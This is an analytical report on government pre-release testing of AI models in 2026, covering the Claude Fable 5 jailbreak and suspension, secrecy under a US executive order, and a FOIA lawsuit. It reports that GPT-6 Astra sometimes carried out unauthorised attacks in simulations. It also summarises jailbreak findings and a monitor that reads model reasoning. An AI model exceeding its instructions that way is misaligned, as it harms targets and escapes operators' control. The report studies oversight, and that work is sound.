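| Other testing prompted it | An earlier report of the same weakness by staff or another tester | The hours of other testing, without its findings |
| UK AISI's finding prompted it | The institute's dated report, and an engineering record that cites it as the reason | The kinds of change that followed, with examples |

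More than one of these explanations can apply to the same change. For example, UK AISI might confirm a weakness that OpenAI already suspected, and OpenAI might then fix it in the current version instead of the next. The government would have brought the protection forward by a few months, but only OpenAI's planning records would show it. Anthropic's account leaves a similar doubt. The company gave government testers a list of weaknesses it had already documented so that they could concentrate on likely targets. This probably helped them find harder problems, but some of their findings may have overlapped with repairs Anthropic was already working on.

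If an attack that worked in June fails in August, the safeguards have improved against that attack, but the retest does not show why the developer improved them. If the developer changed other safeguards at the same time, testers may also be unable to tell whether a particular repair stopped the attack. To find out, they would have to run the same attack on two versions that differ only in that repair.

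The ChatGPT Agent case is, by comparison, fairly convincing evidence that testing led to repairs. OpenAI called the two flaws novel, which implies that its staff had not known about them, and a repair within one business day of CAISI's report is unlikely to have been a coincidence. However, OpenAI is the only source for the timing. NIST endorsed OpenAI's account in general terms, but it had little reason to question one that makes the company look cooperative and the government's testing centre look effective.

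### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes UK AISI's finding that the model sometimes carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, but that section does not name any change made in response.

UK AISI's results suggested at least one easy precaution, which was to state limits on internet use explicitly in the model's instructions. The model behaved this way in 60 of 499 simulated runs when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. OpenAI could have advised customers to take this precaution, but it did not say there whether it had. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments to find out whether the model attacked because it had identified the targets as simulated.

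OpenAI released Astra with a new monitoring system, which reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if the model appears to be exceeding its instructions. This addresses the kind of behaviour that UK AISI saw. But OpenAI attributed the system to its experience of running Astra inside the company, where it had tightened controls after an incident involving earlier models and the AI company Hugging Face. The section on UK AISI's tests gives no dates, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI added the monitoring before or after the tests.

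OpenAI disclosed more about its private testers. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI said that throughout the testing it tracked the findings and whether it had fixed them. The same kind of record for government testers would show which of their findings led to changes. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) cites internal and external testing as evidence that Astra resists jailbreaks, but does not name a government tester.

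### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations could use it, through a defensive cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing.

Government testers examined Fable before its launch. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It did not say whether the government testers had asked for changes. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that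 Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

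Accounts differ on what the government asked Anthropic to do the next day. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

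These versions describe different requests. A company can withdraw a model in 90 minutes but probably cannot train and test a new filter in that time. If officials offered a choice between a repair and withdrawal, Amodei may have refused both or disputed that the flaw was serious enough to justify either. The exact wording and the time of the first call would show which happened, but neither side's public account makes them clear.

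That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls. Anthropic needed government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department's testing centre has no power to block a release, but the department had in effect taken the models off the market under a different law.

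Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the code. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that computer security defenders ordinarily ask. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything officials have said publicly in these accounts, but Anthropic also had the most to lose from the ban.

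The two sides also had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A common scale would make a developer's refusal to fix a flaw easier to interpret, because it would show how serious the flaw was.

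### What Anthropic conceded

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts relayed by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no developer can currently build such safeguards. If the government did make this demand, it later dropped it or accepted less, since Anthropic still says that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

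On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" could mean a repaired filter, a promise of future cooperation, or both.

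The clearest change was a new filter, which Anthropic trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the filter stopped the specific technique described there in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The cause of the change is unusually clear because Anthropic named the report it was responding to. But the finding was Amazon's, and government pressure made the repair urgent, so the episode provides little evidence of whether the government's own pre-launch tests led to any changes.

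The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and it will probably make Fable less useful for defending computer systems, as CyberScoop reported. A government that disclosed only that a company had strengthened its safeguards would omit these drawbacks, though customers would quickly notice them.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

- to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside the testers;
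- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share the resulting repairs for independent testing;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

It said these reflected both existing work and new proposals, so readers can't tell how much the government gained from the dispute. None of the four includes a promise to tell the public what the testers find.

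Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is one of the few cases where a government body is known to have compared safeguards before and after a repair. The praise appears to cover both versions, which would mean that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted Lutnick, the head of their own department, to restrict the model. CAISI has not published a report on Fable, so the public has no success rates for either version and cannot check whether Anthropic summarized CAISI's view fairly. It is also unclear whether the government's earlier testers had come across the technique that Amazon found, and what standard Anthropic had to meet before Lutnick lifted the controls.

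### Limits on who could use the models

A developer can also respond to a government concern by restricting who gets a model, which may leave the model and its filters unchanged.

The government had influenced the list of Mythos users before the Fable dispute. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly complied. The request concerned a customer rather than a weakness in the model.

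In late June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The request came from the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), who said officials were concerned because the model's abilities were comparable to those of Mythos. OpenAI confirmed on its website that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

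OpenAI complied with a request it disliked, but how officials chose the customers is much less clear. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list and received feedback, but that they could not share details of how the White House approved the names. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) described approval as case by case, with no clear criteria for eligibility. The two public statements about the preview don't show whether officials rejected any customer or whether OpenAI objected.

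CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would become generally available two days later. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

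Both descriptions could be partly accurate. The June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, so OpenAI did not need formal permission. But Lutnick had imposed export controls on its competitor two weeks before the preview began, and OpenAI could reasonably have expected trouble if it ignored the request. One person familiar with the Fable case had already told Axios that the arrangement was "a de-facto licensing regime."

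The delay is the only change after testing that these accounts establish for GPT-5.6. They don't show what CAISI found in the additional tests, whether OpenAI changed the safeguards during the preview, or why officials became satisfied. Perhaps CAISI found nothing new and the government only needed more time. Disclosing even that would let the public judge whether the restriction had achieved anything.

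OpenAI also limited access to Astra. In an update before the September release, it said that only a group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and that wider access for defenders would follow. It didn't mention a government request in that passage. OpenAI may well have decided on the limit alone, though it resembles the one officials asked for on GPT-5.6.

### Has any developer refused a change?

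Sacks's statement about Fable is the clearest public claim of a refusal, because both he and Amodei were named and he described a particular request. New Kerala (2026) quoted him as saying "Dario refused." Anthropic disputed that the flaw justified withdrawing the model, as Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* also reported, and it kept Fable available until the controls took effect.

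This case is still a doubtful example of a declined request. Amazon found the flaw. In these accounts, the demand came from the administration, and there is no sign that CAISI asked for the repair. Anthropic also made the repair later, training a filter against the reported technique by June 30, less than three weeks after Sacks said that Amodei had refused. A list that marked requests only as "accepted" or "declined" would be wrong about this case on one date or the other.

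The accounts described here include no case of a developer declining a change requested by CAISI or UK AISI. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the most detailed accounts, and a company has little reason to tell customers about a weakness it decided not to fix. The testing bodies could report such decisions, but they referred readers to the companies. OpenAI reported more than a dozen weaknesses, but its account could have been the same if it had fixed ten and decided the others were not worth fixing.

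The Fable dispute also became public in an unusual way. The government imposed controls that shut off a product with a very large number of users, and each side then had to defend itself. A disagreement over a narrower filter would normally stay confidential between testers and developers. The public is therefore more likely to hear of a refusal that leads to a political fight than one that remains a private disagreement, even if the weakness is the same.

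Developers may also have become less likely to refuse changes since June. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, another developer might make a change it considers pointless, so a lack of refusals would not mean that the companies agreed with the testers.

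## Why did the United States stop publishing, and what does it now withhold?

Press accounts from 2026 give only one explanation for CAISI's silence. Unnamed sources said officials had told it to hold back its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. That can be only part of the reason, because CAISI's last report on an American model came out in December 2024, eighteen months before the reported instruction, and it published two reports on Chinese models afterwards.

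### The announcement that disappeared

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that some people attributed his removal to the administration's hostility towards the company. Chris Fall replaced him the same month.

On May 5 NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fall said in the announcement that the agreements would "help us scale our work in the public interest". By the following Monday the page was gone. Its link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Next Web reported in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* that neither the Commerce Department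 nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions about the removal.

A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported an explanation in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. People familiar with the matter said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed the executive order. The removal is well established because Reuters checked the website, but the reason depends on those unnamed people.

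When the web page was deleted, the public lost the official announcement of the agreements, which also included CAISI's own count of its evaluations. The deletion did not itself cancel the agreements, and none of these reports suggests that the three companies withdrew.

### What Executive Order 14409 makes secret

President Trump signed the order on June 2. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. The order treats different kinds of information differently:

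| Subject | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Benchmarking process for advanced cyber abilities | Classified |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | In the same sentence as the classified process, with no label of its own |
| Results of the benchmarking | Officials share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The voluntary framework | Not classified, with no instruction to publish it |
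| Names of the covered models | Nothing on whether to publish them |
| Tests of biological or chemical abilities | Nothing |
| Reports to Congress or the public | None required |

The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models and "determine the threshold" above which a model is covered. The wording could mean that the classified process sets the threshold or that agencies set it separately, so it is unclear whether the threshold is also classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* treats it as classified. The ambiguity may matter little in practice, because a threshold set as a score on secret tests would tell outsiders little even if officials published it.

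The order is also unclear about what the director of the NSA decides when making "such a determination" after consulting other officials. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, read this as the power to decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. It could also mean the power to decide which models are covered. On either reading, an intelligence agency makes the main decision. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

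The order therefore does not instruct CAISI to stop publishing. Its secret process covers only cyber abilities, so it gives no ground for classifying what CAISI learns about biological or chemical weapons. Officials could still classify those results under other rules if they had a separate reason.

The order promises developers who share a covered model "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, use of the model and nondisclosure, but leaves the wording of those rules to the framework. Its text would allow a narrow rule, which might stop officials from revealing the model's design or letting its weights leak, or a broader one, which might also stop them from telling the public that the model's safeguards had failed.

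The order does not require officials to tell Congress or the public which models they reviewed, what they found or how the developers responded. It also states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so nobody could use it to demand a report. Officials must still carry it out within existing law, including the laws on access to government records.

Much of the press coverage gives a different timetable from the order's. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described a review of up to 30 days before public release. In the order, the 30 days run before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public. If a developer gave its partners a model on September 1 and released it to everyone on October 1, the government could have had it from August 2, two months before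 the public. But the order says "up to" 30 days, so a developer could also offer just one day of early access.

### The reported instruction to stop

The Journal published its article on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. According to its sources, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies.

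In an on-the-record reply, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, that the whole administration was working closely together, and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In her quoted comments, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

Later accounts add less confirmation than the same number of independent reports would, because they may all go back to the same few people. Budd cited the Journal's article in his letter of June 26. Transformer repeated the claim in July, and in August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cited both Transformer and the Journal when he asked the Commerce Department about it.

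Those people also described a struggle over who should test models. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control. These officials were upset because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had been talking to the administration about preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing by any group could slow model releases. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

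Rivalry and security concerns could both have led to the halt. But an official worried only about dangerous details could have asked CAISI to remove them and publish the rest. A halt to all assessments is easier to explain as a pause while officials settled who was in charge and what the new rules would be.

If the pause was meant to last only while agencies carried out the order, it should have ended when they finished. The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete, but by late November CAISI had published no new report on an American model. Officials had not said when companies would start using the framework, so they might reply that agencies were still carrying out the order.

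### What stopped, and for whose models

CAISI published its last report on an American model, OpenAI's o1, in December 2024 and had not published another when the Journal's article appeared. That gap began before the June instruction, though the instruction could have prolonged it. None of these accounts mentions a finished report that CAISI had to withhold.

For Chinese models, any interruption was short. CAISI published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1. It completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026), less than six weeks after the Journal's article. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed on July 23, and NIST updated the web page for that assessment on August 12.

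These dates alone don't reveal a halt, because publication was already irregular before Cairncross is said to have intervened. Eleven weeks passed between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but at least four months had passed between the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat unused inside the government. NIST did not publish a report on DeepSeek's models until September 2025.

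The July reports may have appeared despite the instruction because officials meant it only for American models, lifted it early, or approved the two reports on Chinese models individually. An exception for Chinese models would make political sense, because Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of them "as appropriate". It would also fit the voluntary framework, which reportedly excludes open models. The GLM-5.2 assessment was released nine days after it was completed, which would have left time for White House approval, but ordinary editing could take as long.

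The July reports also differ in how much they reveal about American models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI named three American models and gave their scores. In the Kimi K3 assessment six days later, NIST reported that four publicly released closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, had completed the simulated attack on a company network. The two best succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, but NIST did not name any of the four in the text.

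Citing press reports, Khanna complained mainly that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in its reports on Chinese models. CAISI had tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship in 2025, but none of its listed key findings on GLM-5.2 concerns censorship, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber abilities. CAISI may have withheld such results, or it may not have run the tests.

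AP reported in November that Congress had started asking about the halt in August, but at least one senator, Budd, had objected in a June letter. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", but did not ask them to explain the halt. Khanna asked for the specific justification in his August letter, so AP's date may be right for the first demand for an explanation.

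### A framework that only participants can read

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline" of August 1. The order does not classify the framework, and Axios reported that policymakers and other observers had expected to see details. But the official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

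The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to Forlini's sources. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The White House declined to comment.

It is not even clear whether the document is finished. The White House official called it complete, but Forlini reported that the companies had come to review a "current draft". Axios had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, but on the day of the meeting Semafor reported that those three and Meta had not yet seen the details. The companies may have seen an early draft but not the final version, though this is hard to establish without a published, dated text.

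Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios. They said that a covered frontier model is a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define either condition. It will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

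Because the definition is vague, when an American company releases a powerful closed model and no government comments on it, outsiders cannot tell whether officials decided it was not covered, the company declined a review, or officials reviewed it in secret. Sometimes the developer provides part of the answer. According to Forlini, Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini did not report what the government found.

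During the review of up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and only some employees could use it. Axios does not make clear whether these would be government or company employees. Detailed logs of who used the model would be required. The logs are meant for security, but they could also show which agencies had the model and when, so the government could use them to report at least that much.

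Officials also encouraged companies to send models as close to public release as possible. The tested version would then be more like the released one, but the developer would have less time to fix any problems the testers found. A government that tests late would need to say afterwards whether the developer fixed those problems before launch.

Axios' sources said various administration officials would take part in the review, so no single office would be in charge. That may bring in more expertise, but it leaves no obvious person to announce a result or explain why there is no announcement.

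The government would also help developers choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered model early. The order's stated purpose for this is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, it lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get help with AI tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access could help a bank or utility find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have the same model. It could also give some companies a commercial advantage over others. Axios reported that it was unclear who the partners would be.

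### American access before British access

Under the order, the US government invites developers to give it access before any "other trusted partners". If UK AISI counts as one of those partners, a developer that follows the timetable will show its model to American officials first. However, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and the British government did not answer its questions. A developer might also treat UK AISI's testing as separate from a release to partners and let both governments test at once, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2024.

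The order of access matters because testing time is short. Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model 35 days before launch and gives American officials the first 30 days alone. UK AISI would have five days, too few for even its lightest round of tests and reporting. The developer would have to delay the launch, or UK AISI would finish too late for its findings to change the product before release.

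The public would lose more from a shorter British test than from a shorter American one, because UK AISI still publishes results on American models. Developers also publish findings from UK AISI. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that the companies left out.

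UK AISI still published test results on at least one model after the White House completed its framework. Its findings on GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and OpenAI included some of them in its system card. The published results do not show which government had the model first or whether the British testers had less time than before.

### New names and an informal chain of command

Fall resigned as CAISI's director on July 20. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason and promised a new director in the coming weeks. Khanna, relying on press reports, wrote in his letter that the White House had ousted Fall. Axios reported that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST in early June, took over as CAISI's acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

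NIST had adopted the change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" by the end of September 2026. Its general page on AI, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title in a version dated September 30. CAISI's page under its new name still gives it the task of leading "unclassified evaluations", so the renaming did not make it a secret body. However, anyone looking for its records must now search for three names.

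On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the War Department and the federal personnel office. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

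AP reported on November 8 that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP did not identify. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI and instead sent a statement about the new force and a study of AI risks.

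The account fits the earlier press report that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the centre, but neither shows that the White House has formally taken over the centre. CAISI is still officially part of NIST and the Commerce Department. Some critics told AP that its findings might be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and money.

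An informal chain of command makes it harder to find out who decided to withhold a report. Raman is formally responsible, but he might be following an unwritten request from the White House. Khanna sent his questions about the halt to Lutnick, while Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios. Each office could say that the other made the decision.

AP also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. In late November, the only report in the news section of NIST's page on the centre was still the July assessment of GLM-5.2. That section is incomplete, though, because it also omitted the later assessment of Kimi K3.

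## Can legislators, courts or auditors obtain the withheld records?

Officials who decline to publish a record may still have to show it to a judge, a legislative committee or a government auditor. Since the summer of 2026, an American nonprofit has sued to obtain the voluntary framework, and members of Congress have written to the administration about its testing and review of AI models. The lawsuit has yielded a list of secret documents but none of the documents, and the letters appear to have received no public reply. In answer to a parliamentary question, the British government gave the number of models tested but not their names.

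### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Under FOIA, anyone can ask a federal agency for records it already has, and can sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government in the United States, made a request on August 7, four days after a White House official said the framework was complete. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, records naming the companies involved, and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, which K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes as a government clearinghouse that uses AI to help find and repair software vulnerabilities.

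The group sent the request to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that had restricted Claude Fable 5. It did not send the request to NIST, which houses CAISI, or ask for test results, changes to models or requests that developers had declined. Even if the group obtained everything it asked for, the records would therefore reveal more about the rules for reviewing models than about any particular review.

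On September 1 Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington. According to its *Complaint* (2026), ONCD had replied that limited resources would delay its answer, and OSTP had asked the group to resubmit the request by other means. The other two agencies had missed the ten-day legal deadline for answering the group's request for faster handling.

The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order that would have made the agencies finish their search by September 15 and release the records by September 30. It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that later disclosure would be of little use because new models were already going through the review. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Josh Becker, a California state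 senator, was among those who filed supporting declarations. California's legislature was about to vote on its own AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request, replacing the general demand for records naming companies with one for documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get covered models early. ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail the letter and accompanying index, which Protect Democracy had posted online. ONCD found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, withheld all of them in full, and said it could not separate out any part for release.

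| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed | What they might reveal about the five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | How officials choose and review models |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 | Probably nothing |
| 27 emails and one letter to AI labs, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | Which models officials reviewed, and limits on their release |

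The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. If the agencies had agreed only to search for records and respond, they could have complied without releasing anything.

ONCD's index reveals that officials were approving customers before they had finished the rules. The earliest listed message clearing partners for a covered model predates the framework by five weeks. The dates fit the partial return of Claude Mythos 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6, both in late June. Officials were still sending such messages in mid-September, but the index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, does not show whether they were following the new framework by then. The government cited only the draft executive order as a record of its legal authority and listed no terms for taking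 part in GOLD EAGLE.

### How well the exemptions fit the records

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. ONCD claimed it for the framework and the messages to AI labs, and wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official had told Axios that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy relied on that statement in its complaint and said it was not asking for classified benchmarks or thresholds.

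The official may have been wrong, the framework may include a classified passage, or someone may have classified it later. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify a document after receiving a FOIA request for it, but they must consider each document separately and a senior official must take part. A judge could ask ONCD who classified the framework and when. It would also help to know whether everyone who went through it with White House staff on August 4 had a security clearance.

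Exemption 3 covers information that another statute specifically protects. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted for this purpose, and notes that courts have sometimes disagreed. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government. These are, roughly, technical details of attacks and vulnerabilities, and ways of stopping them.

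A framework that officials wrote themselves doesn't obviously fit either category, and neither does the name of a bank that may use a model early. ONCD would have a better case for withholding a particular passage, such as one in an email to a lab that described a vulnerability. The 2015 law was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it, but its expiry would not help Protect Democracy much, because the law would still protect information that companies shared before then.

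If a judge accepts the government's use of Exemption 3, the government may be able to withhold more than the sensitive passages. According to FOIA Advisor, a website that follows FOIA litigation, a court said that agencies need not release the harmless parts of records properly withheld under this exemption. The court also accepted a provision of the 2018 export control law as a ground for withholding records. The government could withhold its records on the Fable suspension on the same ground, because the Commerce Department used export controls in that case.

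Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtained from others. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government with an assurance of privacy. ONCD said the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted. This is a plausible reason to withhold the customers' names, since a company would not normally give competitors its client list. It is a weaker reason to withhold the model's name, the approval date or the number of partners, which officials could release with the customers' names blacked out.

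Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD relied on its protections for officials' deliberations before a decision, communications with the president, and lawyers' advice to their clients. The draft executive order easily qualifies for the exemption. Officials wrote it before the president had decided, and it reportedly included a discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch.

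The exemption is less convincing for the framework. A finished policy isn't part of the deliberations that came before it, and officials presented this one to companies at a White House meeting. The presidential communications privilege can protect final documents, but courts have limited it. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely within the government. ONCD can still argue that the framework was a draft, because some press accounts described the version shown to companies as one.

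### What a judge can order

A judge in a FOIA case reviews the agency's decision afresh, and the agency must justify each withholding. In most cases it must also show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure, a requirement Congress added in 2016. The judge may read the disputed records in private, which would not take long with 60 pages. The judge can then order full release, release with some passages blacked out, a further search or a more detailed index. In national security cases, however, judges usually give great weight to officials' sworn statements about the likely damage, so Protect Democracy could lose even if it has good arguments against Exemption 1.

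Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on November 6. Even if a court ruled for the group, the government could appeal, which might delay disclosure.

Other FOIA cases in the same court have moved slowly because agencies had so many records to search and process. In May 2026 Judge Howell ordered several agencies to fulfil a request from the Democratic National Committee, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Ordered to Fulfill DNC's Records Inquiry* (2026) reported. In July she demanded an explanation from two immigration agencies that had not complied. One of them still had 116,779 potentially relevant records after narrowing its search. Her *Minute order* (2026) required the agencies to process 1,000 pages a month. At that rate, the agency would need almost ten years even if each record were only one page long. In the Protect Democracy case,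 the agencies have already found the records, and the only dispute is whether they may withhold them.

Under FOIA, a judge cannot order an agency to create a record it does not have, such as a list of the models CAISI has tested if CAISI never made one. If a tester suggested a new filter on a phone call and nobody made a note, a request for "all declined requests" would find no record of the suggestion. A judge also cannot order the release of a properly classified record on the grounds that the public would benefit, because the exemptions ONCD claimed do not allow courts to weigh the public interest against the government's reasons for withholding it.

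### Which offices have to answer

Someone seeking the test results would do better to ask NIST for CAISI's reports to developers, the developers' replies, and any written requests for changes. NIST could still cite Exemption 4 for what the companies told it and Exemption 1 for anything classified. But much of CAISI's work is officially unclassified, and CAISI wrote its findings itself rather than receiving them from the companies.

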